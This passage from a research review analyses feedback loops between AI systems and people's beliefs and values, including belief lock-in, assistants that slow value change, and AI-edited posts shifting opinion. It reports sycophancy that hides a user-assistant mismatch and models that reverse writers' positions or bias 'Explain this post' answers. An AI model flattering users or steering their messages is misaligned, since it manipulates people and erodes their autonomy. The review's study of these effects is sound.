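Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences, including how they change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender needs to learn these to tell welcome influence from manipulation. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recipe app that changed this taste would be helping him. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. Nora's assistant could ask whether she wants to become a pop fan.

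Kanwal and Tran also call their five conditions meta-preferences, but they chose the conditions themselves, and users may want something different. Someone entering a monastery, for example, may hope for the kind of large, rapid change that bounded influence would forbid.

Meta-preferences are also open to influence. Ashton and Franklin consider them more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. But Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then get the user's consent to change their other preferences, though they don't know how easy this would be. An assistant that someone confides in every day may have more opportunity to do this than a video feed, but this is a guess.

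Idealized preferences don't avoid this difficulty. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that the requirements defining them are meta-preferences. A person who doesn't mind being inconsistent might reject a version of their preferences that someone else made consistent.

A developer who relies on meta-preferences must therefore choose among the ones Nora had at the start, has now or will have at the end, which is the same problem the eight rules are meant to solve. Recording them before she first uses the assistant would protect them from its influence, but would also hold her to standards she might later have good reason to reject.

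### Other people, institutions and retraining

An AI could keep its influence on each person small and still have a large effect on a group. Suppose three people rate the importance of tradition at 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and their assistants draw all of them to 5. Nobody moves by more than a point, but the disagreement disappears. Carroll and colleagues suggest adapting their model to a society by using its combined preferences in place of one person's. If those combined preferences were an average, the model would not show this change, because the average was 5 before and after. Detecting it requires a model that tracks individual people and how they influence one another.

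One-person models also include little about the institutions that build and sell AI. Kanwal and Tran include a variable for how a product presents its options, but don't model why a company chooses one design over another. Carroll and colleagues show that unwanted influence is hard to avoid even for designers who care only about users' welfare, and they expect commercial pressure to make the problem worse.

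Finally, these models leave out repeated retraining, and small effects can build up over many rounds of it. If each version of a music assistant converted a tenth of the remaining jazz listeners to pop, only about 39% of the original jazz listeners would be left when the tenth version arrived. The developer's data would show only a steady fall in demand for jazz.

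## The lock-in hypothesis in theory and simulation

Repeated retraining can also make a population overconfident. A chatbot that learned its answer from the public may seem to each user like an independent second opinion, so people who consult it can become more confident without anyone learning anything new. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict that this feedback loop will eventually lead people to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. They support the prediction with a mathematical model and a simulation in which language models stand in for people, and also look for signs of the loop in real ChatGPT conversations.

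In the earlier road example, the assistant treated support it had helped create as evidence of what residents wanted. Qiu and colleagues base their argument on this mistake and ask what happens when an AI and its users both keep making it.

### How the model works

Suppose 100 people and an AI want to know the depth of a lake. In every round, each takes a reading, which is right on average but has some random error. Each keeps a private estimate, the average of their own readings so far. Their confidence grows with each reading, so it can be measured by the number of readings they have taken.

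Each of them also forms a combined belief by adding in what others reported in the previous round. Say a woman has taken 10 readings that average 30 meters, and the AI reports 34 meters with a confidence worth 50 readings. If her trust in the AI is 0.2, she counts its report as 10 readings. Her combined belief is then 32 meters, with a confidence worth 20 readings. She reports this belief to the AI in the next round, and the AI adds it to what everyone else reported.

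This would be the right way to combine the sources if they were independent, but some of the AI's 50 readings came from her in earlier rounds, and she counts them again as if they were new. The AI does the same with her report, which already includes its earlier answer. They see only each other's combined beliefs, so neither can tell which readings are new and which they have already counted.

Qiu and colleagues put the trust levels in a trust matrix, W, which is a grid with a row and a column for every agent, human or AI. The entry in row i and column j is how much agent i trusts agent j. At 0, agent i ignores agent j. At 1, it trusts j's belief as much as its own, and above 1 it trusts j's belief more. If p lists everyone's private confidence and q lists their combined confidence, then one round of updating is:

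q(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + W q(t)

The estimates follow the same rule, each weighted by its confidence. In the human-AI version, the AI's trust in each person is λ₁ and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. People don't talk to one another, so all other entries are 0.

### The threshold

Private confidence grows by one reading per round, but recycled confidence can grow much faster. How fast depends on the spectral radius of the trust matrix, which is the factor by which sharing beliefs eventually multiplies confidence at each step. According to the theorem, if the spectral radius is below 1, everyone's belief converges on the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, at least one agent's belief has zero probability of converging on the truth, and in the human-AI version this is true of everyone's belief.

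With N agents, one of them the AI, the spectral radius is the square root of (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. Beliefs therefore settle on an error when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The product measures how much one person's reading adds on a round trip to the AI and back to everybody. With 101 agents and both trusts at 0.05, the AI counts the person's reading as 0.05 of a reading, and each of the 100 people then takes 0.05 of that from the AI, so together they add 0.25 of a reading. Each later round trip adds a quarter of what the previous one added, so all the round trips together never add more than a third of a reading.

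With both trusts at 0.2, the first round trip adds 4 readings, the second adds 16, and the tenth adds more than a million. Readings from the first few rounds eventually outweigh everything people measure later, so beliefs freeze wherever the early errors left them. In simulations, beliefs moved toward the truth when the product was 0.9 and settled on a wrong value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

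The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private estimate, probably by mistake, since the proof in the appendix uses the combined belief. The theorem would be false for the private estimate, because the average of more and more unbiased readings converges on the truth whatever the trust matrix.

A belief that is "false" in the theorem's sense can also be close to the true value, because the theorem only rules out ending up exactly at that value. With 101 agents and both trusts at 0.2, the equations give a typical final error of less than a tenth of the error in a single reading, because the early errors of 100 people largely cancel out.

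Freezing would matter more if the truth could change, but in the model it is fixed. If a drought lowered the lake after round 20, all later readings combined would get only about a millionth of the weight. People would grow more confident in the old depth each round, even though their own instruments showed a different one.

### Whether the AI adds people up or averages them

Qiu and colleagues call their condition relatively weak because, with 101 agents, it holds when both trusts are just above 0.1. But this assumes that the AI trusts each person the same amount regardless of how many people there are. An AI that trusted a million users at 0.1 each would be as confident as if it had the full evidence of 100,000 people. Models trained on human ratings may work more like an average. Doubling the number of raters gives the developer a more precise picture of what raters like, but it doesn't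 obviously make the model state its answers twice as confidently.

If the AI averages people, it divides a fixed amount of trust, c, among them all, so λ₁ = c/(N − 1). The number of people then cancels out, and the condition for lock-in becomes c × λ₂ > 1, which is much harder to meet. If the AI gives the public as a whole the weight of one person (c = 1), people have to trust the AI more than themselves for lock-in to occur. The table shows the difference for 100 people and one AI.

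| AI's trust in each person (λ₁) | People's trust in the AI (λ₂) | 100 × λ₁ × λ₂ | Where beliefs end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | At the truth |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | At an error |
| 0.01 (an average, c = 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | At the truth |
| 0.01 (an average, c = 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | At an error |

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a footnote. They write that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with 5 friends.

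Qiu and colleagues argue that personalizing AI for each user merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. But for one person and one AI, the formula's condition for lock-in is λ₁ × λ₂ > 1, so at least one of them must trust the other more than itself. A flattering assistant and a user who defers to it might meet this condition, but not if each trusts itself more than the other.

Averaging can still lead people astray, though less dramatically. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each receive one piece of information at the start and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and an AI. They don't keep track of confidence, so it can't grow without limit. They always end up agreeing, but the belief they agree on can be wrong.

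Suppose Ann starts with an estimate of 4 and Ben with 8, and they talk as equals and settle on 6. Now add an AI whose training data is 90% Ann's and 10% Ben's, so that it starts at 4.4. If Ann and Ben move a fifth of the way towards the AI's estimate in each round, and the AI moves a fifth of the way towards theirs, all three settle on 5.2. Ann's initial estimate has then counted for more than Ben's, though her information was no better.

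A developer rarely knows exactly who listens to whom, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether some range of training weights would improve on learning without AI across many possible social networks. Their main result is that such a range exists if the AI updates slowly enough, but not if it updates too quickly, because it then keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced. This complicates the advice to keep alignment targets up to date. They also find that several local AIs, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, do better than no AI in every setting they consider, even if the AIs update quickly.

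### Whether people would notice

The lock-in theorem treats people and AI systems the same way, so it should also apply to a village. If 100 villagers each trusted each of the other 99 at just 0.02, the spectral radius would be 1.98, far above the threshold. Close communities would then have frozen their beliefs long before computers existed. Some false beliefs have lasted for centuries, and Qiu and colleagues mention geocentrism, the idea that the Sun goes around the Earth, but astronomers eventually overturned it. Beliefs presumably stay open to change because people discount claims they have heard before, or lose trust in sources that turn out to be wrong.

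The model largely excludes this, since its main version keeps trust constant and an extension lets trust vary only if it changes slowly and the product always stays above 1. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that constant trust is realistic when people get no feedback. In an experiment without feedback, 144 psychology students didn't systematically change how much they relied on an AI assistant after talking to it, whether it was helpful or unhelpful. In an otherwise identical experiment with feedback, reliance on the two kinds of assistant diverged.

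Constant trust is therefore a reasonable assumption for questions people can't check, but an odd one for the lake, where everyone gets a new reading each round. A person whose instrument kept contradicting the AI would probably start to doubt one of them.

People who knew about the loop could also lower their trust on purpose. With 100 people and an AI that trusts each of them at 0.2, they would have to cut their own trust from 0.2 to 0.05. This would work, but they would lose much of what the AI had learned from everyone else. It would be better to count each piece of evidence only once.

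Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tried to teach language models to ignore repeated reports. They gave two small models invented reports, with labels showing which ones only repeated earlier reports. After ordinary training on the task, eight repetitions still shifted a model's answer by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to move a 50% belief to about 73%. Additional training to ignore repetitions cut this shift by about 90%, and the models still responded to new evidence. The additional training also helped in a simulated loop, where the model's confidence determined how often simulated people repeated its claims.

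In these tests, the models didn't have to work out which reports were copies. Outside the laboratory, a web page rarely comes with a record of the chatbot conversation that inspired it, and a person may not remember where an opinion came from.

Another possible remedy is to give the AI its own evidence. Qiu and colleagues list human fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people among the forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong these forces are. In their equations, the AI already takes its own measurements, yet the threshold for lock-in depends only on trust. A better instrument would bring the locked-in beliefs closer to the truth but wouldn't prevent lock-in. For that, the AI would have to rely less on what people report. This is easier when the AI can measure the answer itself, as with the depth of a lake, than for most questions people ask a chatbot.

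### A simulation with language models as people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano play 100 people and one "authority". The four topics came from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and included whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis, and whether population decline is good for future young people.

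In every round, each agent gives the authority its opinion. The authority also sees opinions from the rest of the group and replies with its own. The agent then updates its opinion, using a prompt that describes the authority as an expert and specifies how much to trust it. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scores every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, whose ends represent two extreme positions.

On all four topics, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on Ginsburg began in two camps that together averaged about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that the pattern held across eight runs, including runs with different starting opinions.

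Some of this convergence probably comes from the instructions. The prompt requires the authority to choose one of the existing opinions. It also requires agents to take an "unambiguous stance" and forbids them to call the issue complex. Agents that follow these rules will tend to leave the middle of the scale. In the printed logs, the authority also sees only five other opinions at a time. If agents keep copying from such small samples, rare opinions can disappear by chance.

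GPT-4.1-nano's own leanings may have mattered even more, since it played every role. Agents who began by strongly believing that population decline would harm future generations ended up believing that it would benefit them. Under the theory, a loop amplifies what people already believe, so this reversal has no obvious explanation if the loop only recycled the group's opinions.

The logs on Ginsburg also support this. In each of the five exchanges that Qiu and colleagues print, the authority saw at least one critical opinion but never called her decision a failure. In one exchange, an agent considered the decision selfish, and the authority replied that it had been a complex balance of duty and resilience. The agent's next prompt nevertheless stated that the authority also thought the decision selfish, and the agent became more critical. This may be an isolated error, but it occurs in one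 of only five printed exchanges.

An earlier version replaced the simulated people with simple programs that updated probabilities by Bayes' rule, and kept a language model as the authority. The programs' probability that Barack Obama was a good president rose from 50% to 89%. They had no initial majority to amplify, so this result is also hard to attribute to the loop alone.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar problem in one of their designs and discarded that design. In that simulation, users learned from a chatbot tutor and then edited a shared list of 100 statements, which the tutor also read. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the whole list (research integrity in one run and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other). But the program deleted any statement that fell below the hundredth place, and when they removed this rule, the effect disappeared.

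A useful control would be a run in which the authority never sees the group's opinions. If agents still converged on the same positions, the feedback loop could not be the cause. The simulation also can't test whether the final beliefs resist evidence, because no new evidence enters it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and want to add new evidence in future work.

### From beliefs to values

A belief about the lake's depth can be false because the lake has an actual depth. It isn't clear that there is a true answer to whether privacy matters more than safety, and nobody has an instrument for measuring it whose readings are right on average. The theorem therefore can't show that a population has settled on the wrong values, or that people below the threshold will converge on the right ones.

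People also have less reason to treat values as estimates. Someone who thinks the lake is 30 meters deep should reconsider if 100 careful neighbors say 34, but a person who values solitude needn't value it less after learning that most people prefer company.

Part of the mechanism may still apply, because what other people value is a matter of fact. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that most of her neighbors accept security cameras on their street. She drops her objection, and the chatbot's next version counts her among those who accept cameras and tells her neighbors that the majority has grown. The residents could reach a consensus on a view that few of them would have reached separately. This also assumes that people adjust their values, or at least what they say about them, to what they think the majority wants. Many disputes about values also depend on ordinary facts, such as what population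 decline would do to wages, and people can double-count evidence about those facts.

Qiu and colleagues intend their hypothesis to cover values. They worry that where no objective truth exists, people may converge on harmful views such as racism, but nothing in their equations represents harm. Their warning sign for lock-in, a loss of diversity, would also appear if people came to agree for good reasons. A funding proposal by Qiu and others on the website Manifund, *Operationalizing value lock in from frontier AI systems*, calls the problem "premature value lock-in". Deciding when agreement is premature would require a standard for when people have thought about a question long enough.

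*Martingale Score* (2025), a later paper by He, Qiu and two others, proposes a measure of how rationally language models reason. The measure may help with questions that have no agreed answer. A martingale is a quantity whose current value doesn't predict the direction of its next change, and a rational person's beliefs should behave like one. Someone who is 60% sure of something today and expects to be 70% sure tomorrow should already be 70% sure. Recycled evidence breaks this rule because it keeps moving beliefs in the direction they already lean.

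This kind of test could detect double-counting on a moral question even if no one knows the right answer. It would be of little use for studying someone who came to care more about privacy after a burglary or less about status after an illness, because neither change has to involve a mistake in reasoning. Modeling such changes requires assumptions about what influences people's values besides evidence, such as their living conditions and the people they spend time with.

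## Population models of changing values and personal AI assistants

In the oldest mathematical models of social influence, people change their opinions only in response to other people's opinions, not evidence. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Suppose Priya rates the importance of privacy at 0 out of 10 and Quentin rates it at 10. Each round, Priya gives her own view 80% of the weight and Quentin's 20%, while Quentin gives his own 60% and hers 40%. After one round they are at 2 and 6, and they eventually agree on about 3.3, which is closer to Priya's starting view because she gives Quentin's view less weight than he gives hers. As long as influence can reach everyone, directly or through others, the group ends up with a single opinion.

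Real groups often don't reach agreement. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness to the model, so that people keep giving some weight to the opinion they started with. If Priya and Quentin each give half the weight to their first opinion and otherwise average as before, their opinions settle at 1.25 and 7.5, so each has influenced the other but they never agree.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on both models. They give every member of a population a personal AI assistant in a world whose conditions change. The assistant works somewhat like Friedkin and Johnsen's stubbornness, since it pulls its user towards the user's own past. But it also keeps updating its picture of the user, so the point it pulls towards moves.

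### A user, an assistant and a changing town

Suppose Rosa lives in a farming village that is becoming an industrial town. Farming rewarded deference to elders, and factory work rewards self-reliance. Three positions on a scale between these values describe her situation:

- V is what Rosa values now.
- M is the assistant's model of what she values.
- E, the environment, is the set of values that would serve her best in current conditions.

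One number per position is enough to follow the argument, but the full simulation uses 60: 40 for values that matter across society and 20 for values that matter only within a subculture.

At every step, the assistant moves its picture of Rosa a fraction of the way towards her current values. This fraction is the AI learning rate, λ:

M(t + 1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

Rosa's own values change for four reasons:

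V(t + 1) = V(t) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + social pull + random change

The term with w represents individual learning, in which Rosa finds out what works in the town and adjusts. The term with α, the AI influence strength, draws her towards the assistant's picture of her. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they expect people to trust an assistant more when it serves their recorded values more faithfully, which gives it more influence. The social pull moves Rosa towards the average of her neighbors in a social network, and the random change represents personal experimentation.

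By default, the simulation has 1,000 users, with α and λ set to 0.1 and both w and the strength of the social pull set to 0.05. These values are illustrative and not estimated from data. A user's utility falls as her values move away from E. She delegates some tasks to the assistant, which carries them out according to M.

### How far behind a user falls

If E moves in one direction at a steady speed v, and we ignore the neighbors and the random changes, Rosa and her assistant eventually move at speed v too, each a fixed distance behind E.

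The assistant moves λ(V − M) per step. For this to equal v, it must trail Rosa by v/λ. Learning moves Rosa forward by w(E − V), while the assistant pulls her back by α times its distance from her, or αv/λ. The difference must also equal v, which gives her lag:

E − V = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, Rosa holds the values that suited the town 20 steps ago when α is 0, 40 steps ago when it is 0.1, and 100 steps ago when it is 0.4. If a step were a month, raising α from 0 to 0.4 would lengthen her lag from under two years to more than eight.

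Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady drift the total cost always rises with the level of influence, α, so any fixed influence above zero adds to it. A more up-to-date assistant does less harm because it pulls towards more recent values. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag at the strongest influence from 100 steps to 36.

These long lags also depend on society moving in one direction for a long time. When E wanders at random instead in the simulations of gradual change, it often moves back towards a user who is behind. Her typical distance from E, by the same equations, is then only about 3, 4 and 7 steps for the three levels of α.

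### Sudden shocks and the trust trap

If the factories instead arrive all at once, Rosa begins to adjust, but the assistant's model of her still reflects her old values, so its influence works against each change she makes. With the settings above, she covers half the distance to the new E in 14 steps without AI influence, in 25 steps with α at 0.1 and in 66 with α at 0.4. In the simulations, recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

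What Tomašev and colleagues call lock-in is a long delay, because another of their theorems shows that the effects of any single shock eventually fade. They describe a population with α at 0.5 as trapped after one extreme shock, but that simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. At the default settings, the equations give a remaining gap at that point of just over a third of the shock, compared with 6% for a population with α at 0.1. Beliefs in Qiu and colleagues' model can freeze permanently, but Rosa never gives present conditions less weight.

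The trust trap arises because Rosa decides how much to use the assistant by how well its picture of her values matches her actual values. Under steady drift, the mismatch between the two is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. The assistant therefore seems equally well matched to her whether she is 20 or 100 steps behind the town, and at the default drift speed she would use it more than 99% of the time in either case.

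Sycophancy can hide even a large mismatch between user and assistant. In the model, a mismatch of 0.5 would normally cut use to 29%, but use stays at 88% if sycophancy removes 90% of the penalty for that mismatch.

The trap is weaker in the equations than in the description, because use determines how many tasks Rosa delegates but doesn't appear in the equation for her values. Even if she stopped using the assistant, it would influence her values as strongly as before. In a more realistic version, α would rise and fall with use. Sycophancy would then prolong the assistant's influence on users' values, and a user who noticed the mismatch could escape it.

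### Subcultures

Tomašev and colleagues prove that if everyone faces the same conditions, the population's average follows the same path whatever the social network looks like. The results on lag and shocks are therefore, in effect, results about one person.

Neighbors do matter when groups face different conditions. Suppose self-reliance (+1) suits Rosa's town and deference (−1) still suits a fishing village nearby. If one resident of each place learns equally from local conditions and from the other resident, they settle at +1/3 and −1/3. As their influence on each other grows, both approach 0, which suits neither place. Tomašev and colleagues call this "normative mode collapse". They prove that, when the collapse is complete, the average loss equals the variance of the groups' ideal values, so a more diverse society loses more.

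Conditions in the two places don't change, so each assistant's model of its user eventually becomes accurate and stops influencing the user. The residents would therefore end up at the same points without assistants. The collapse also depends on who talks to whom. In one simulation, users relinked every ten steps to the ten people closest to them in values, and subcultures survived as separate clusters.

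AI contributes to homogenization only in extensions of the model. In one, assistants also learn from each other, for example through AI-generated training data. Their representations of their users become more alike, and each assistant then pulls its user towards the middle. If the assistants learn from each other much faster than from their users, an α of 0.1 is enough to bring two residents who have never met to +1/3 and −1/3. Another extension adds values that the developer sets, which also draw everyone towards one point.

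### Double stagnation

So far the town has changed regardless of what its residents value. But schools, employers and courts respond to public opinion, so residents who adapt slowly may slow their institutions too. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". They model it by pulling E towards the population's average values with a strength κ, which they call institutional responsiveness. E then moves at the outside speed minus κ times the users' lag. Since the lag itself depends on how fast E moves, the speed settles at:

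outside speed / (1 + (κ/w) × (1 + α/λ))

The table uses the earlier settings and a κ of 0.05. Lags are in steps of outside drift.

| AI influence strength (α) | Lag if institutions ignore opinion | Pace of change if institutions follow opinion | Lag if institutions follow opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1/2 of the outside rate | 10 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 1/3 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 1/6 | 17 |

When institutions follow opinion, the pace of change halves even without AI, and an AI influence of 0.4 cuts the remaining pace to a third. But people's lag behind their institutions grows only from 10 steps to 17. A survey of how well people's values fit their society would therefore miss most of the slowdown, because society would have slowed too.

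This extension also changes what E means. In the basic model, E depends on outside conditions, such as an aging population or a new technology. Here it also depends on custom. Employers may wait for public opinion to shift before they change their rules, but other conditions, such as a rising sea level, don't depend on opinion.

### The adaptive remedy

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant should reduce its influence when the user falls behind. In their rule, α shrinks at a rate that depends on the squared distance between V and E, then returns to its normal level once the user has caught up. In simulation, this freed a user who was held back after a shock when α was fixed at 0.8. But when only α changed, the assistant's picture stayed near the old values and pulled the user back once α recovered. Raising λ while lowering α largely prevented this relapse.

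To follow this rule, the assistant has to know how far Rosa is from E, but the model doesn't give it that information. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would need substitute signals. One candidate is how fast the user is changing, which the assistant could estimate by comparing her with its picture of her. But strong influence also weakens this signal. After a shock, the gap between Rosa and the picture grows to a quarter of the shock's size when α is 0, but to less than a tenth when α is 0.4. The signal is also ambiguous, because a user whose values are changing quickly may be adapting to a new job or falling for a fraudster.

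Keeping λ high all the time would be simpler, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that very fast updating could make the system oscillate. The advice seems to conflict with Acemoglu and colleagues' finding that an AI can do harm by updating too quickly, but people in their model receive information only once. Rosa learns from the town at every step, so her latest values always contain something new.

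### An assistant that knows only the past

Most of the disadvantages above follow from the assumption that the assistant knows only the user's past values. Such an assistant can only hold back a user who is adapting. It also does delegated work worse than she would, because it is even further behind the town than she is, and the model doesn't count the time it saves her. A real assistant is trained on text that includes accounts of many other industrial towns, so it could explain to Rosa what factory work rewards before she found out for herself.

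Suppose we change the equations so that half of the assistant's pull is towards E and half is towards its picture of Rosa. At an α of 0.4, her lag falls from 100 steps to 12, compared with 20 steps without an assistant. With these settings, the assistant speeds her up whenever more than a third of its pull is towards E, however strong the pull is.

Tomašev and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the user learns about the world partly from the assistant's picture of her. If that picture replaces half of what Rosa would have learned about the town, her lag at an α of 0.1 rises from 40 steps to 90. Whether AI slows or speeds adaptation therefore depends on how much assistants repeat people's past views to them and how much they tell people about the present. The model can't show how much real products do of each.

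The model also treats E as right by definition. In Germany after 1933, E would have moved towards hostility to Jews, so an assistant that held its users to their earlier values would count as harmful. Yet the 66 steps that Rosa needs to get halfway to a new norm would be protective in that case. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, and that an attachment to earlier preferences could protect people when a society erodes human rights.

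They also list other simplifications. Real people sometimes move away from an influence instead of towards it. A single α is unlikely to fit all of a person's values, and people differ in which assistants they use and how easily they are swayed. Nobody in the simulation is born or dies, which limits it to changes within a generation. This is a large omission if Inglehart is right that priorities form early.

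### When AI edits what people say to each other

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that edits the messages people send each other and, unlike Rosa's assistant, has opinions of its own. The researchers asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

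The edits leaned in consistent directions. On a set of Twitter posts, Google's Gemma 3 shifted the opinions expressed in favor of feminism, legal abortion and action on climate change, and against atheism. Some edits reversed the writer's position, as when one model turned a post that called climate change a hoax into a call for climate action. But Gemma's edits favored both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the lean may come from a cheerful tone rather than politics.

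To estimate the effect on a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues add the AI to Friedkin and Johnsen's model. People still give some weight to their first opinion, but they see their neighbors' opinions only after the AI has edited them. In the simplest version, each edit moves an opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards a point that the AI treats as neutral. This has the same effect as giving everyone an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes.

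Suppose the average opinion on a topic is 0.4, slightly against, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 0.9. A single round of editing shifts the average post by 0.05. But the edited posts influence readers, who then write posts from their new positions, which the AI edits again. If everyone has the same stubbornness, s, and exerts as much influence as they receive, the final shift is the one-round shift multiplied by:

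(1 − s) / (1 − m(1 − s))

Here m is the share of the original opinion that remains after an edit, 0.9 in this case. With s at 0.2, the multiplier is about 2.9 and the average ends at 0.54, slightly in favor. With s at 0.6, the multiplier is about 0.6, so the population shifts less than one would expect from a single round of edits.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on the real follower network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using Gemma's measured edits and assuming that 60% of users relied on Gemma. The long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-round bias. The study simulated people's responses to the edits and had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often people would accept such edits or how far readers would change their minds.

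A platform's instructions to a model can also introduce bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses the chatbot Grok, and tested it on 78 old posts about abortion. On pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the writer's side and 10% opposed it. On pro-life posts, most claims supported the writer's side and only 4% opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced the difference to one line in X's published instructions, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

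### Societies of simulated agents

Some researchers replace the equations with language models that play the members of a society. An early example, *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), simulated the years 2000 to 2050 with one generation per decade. Each agent had a personality, a career and a set of values. An observer scored the agents on how well their behavior and questionnaire answers fitted the norms of the time. The top scorers survived, and their offspring, which combined their traits with some random changes, replaced the bottom scorers.

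The top scorers' behavior then shaped the next decade's norms, but in a direction the researchers had chosen in advance, such as using technology to end poverty and provide universal healthcare. Li and colleagues report that the agents matched the changing norms better over time while remaining competent at general tasks.

The improvement isn't surprising, because the procedure repeatedly removed the agents that fitted worst. The simulation shows that developers could keep agents up to date by selecting among them, without retraining the underlying language model. But it doesn't show that the norms deserved to be followed. If the norms had been chosen to move towards persecution, the same procedure would have produced agents willing to persecute. The simulation also contains no people, so it can't show how people's values would change in response to the agents.

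Agents outside such simulations do not automatically follow norms, either. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which agents shopping online and using discussion forums violated cultural and social norms more than 40% of the time.

*Interactive Alignment* (2026) models an economy in which AI agents, rather than an outside observer, enforce the norms. They can refuse to trade with agents that break the rules. In the model, enforcement works better when agents adjust it and their generosity to humans based on the current state of the agent population. Enforcement also requires production to stay largely decentralized, because an agent that doesn't depend on others loses little when they refuse to trade with it.

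### Where the models agree

In the models of Tomašev and colleagues and Tsirtsis and colleagues, a small but constant pull from AI can have a large effect, especially on people who have little else to rely on. Doubling the rate at which Rosa learns from the town halves her lag. When AI edits people's posts, the population never shifts by more than we would expect from a single round of edits, as long as stubbornness is one half or more.

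Keeping an earlier opinion protects people from a biased editor in one model, but stops Rosa from adapting to her town in the other. Which model is the better guide depends on whether the greater danger is an AI with views of its own or a failure to keep up with the world, which may differ from one value to another.

Each basic model also includes only half of the feedback loop. Rosa's assistant learns from her but contributes no views, while the editor influences people with its views without learning from them. If a company retrained an editing tool on posts the tool had already edited, the loop would include both halves.

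Several of the main results follow directly from the models' assumptions. An assistant with information only about the past slows change, averaging erases differences, and a biased editor moves opinion toward its bias. It is harder to guess that repeated edits can shift a population several times further than a single round, or that a user's satisfaction with her assistant doesn't indicate how much it has slowed change in her values.

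The size of these effects in practice depends on quantities such as α, λ and w, which Tomašev and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Researchers could estimate α by randomly giving some people an assistant before a predictable change, such as a move to a new country, and comparing how quickly values adjust in people with and without one.

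## Laboratory experiments on AI influence and feedback loops

In most laboratory experiments on AI influence, researchers fix the AI's behavior in advance and measure its effect on people. These experiments can estimate how strongly an AI influences its users, usually over an hour or less, but they can't test co-evolution because nothing the participants do changes the AI. To test co-evolution, researchers have to train an AI on people's judgments and then show its output to people, which few have done.

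### A loop built on sad and happy faces

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built such a loop around a simple visual task. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it labeled 65% of new sets "more sad".

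The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose people answered at random but chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A program trained to match as many answers as possible should label every set "more sad", which matches 53% of them. If it gave that label to a random 53% of the sets, it would match only about 50%. Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers with this 53% bias, and it labeled every set "more sad". When they used correct answers and flipped only 3% of them, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

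Preference training could similarly exaggerate raters' slight preferences, such as their preference for overused words. But the effect may be weaker, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and developers can limit how much preference training changes a model.

In the last stage, 50 new people did the face task alone and then did 300 more trials with the program. In each of these trials they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could change their own. When the program disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. The answers they gave before seeing the program's also shifted, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last, so they had learned the bias and were not just deferring to the program.

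Glickman and Sharot ran the same procedure with people in place of the program. These people saw earlier participants' answers, then judged new sets and chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not a detectable increase from 53%. People who then saw this group's answers did not become more biased. In two further versions, Glickman and Sharot misled participants about whether the answers came from a person or an AI.

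| Actual source of the answers | Source that participants believed | Switched after a disagreement | "More sad" answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Human | Human | 11% | No upward trend |

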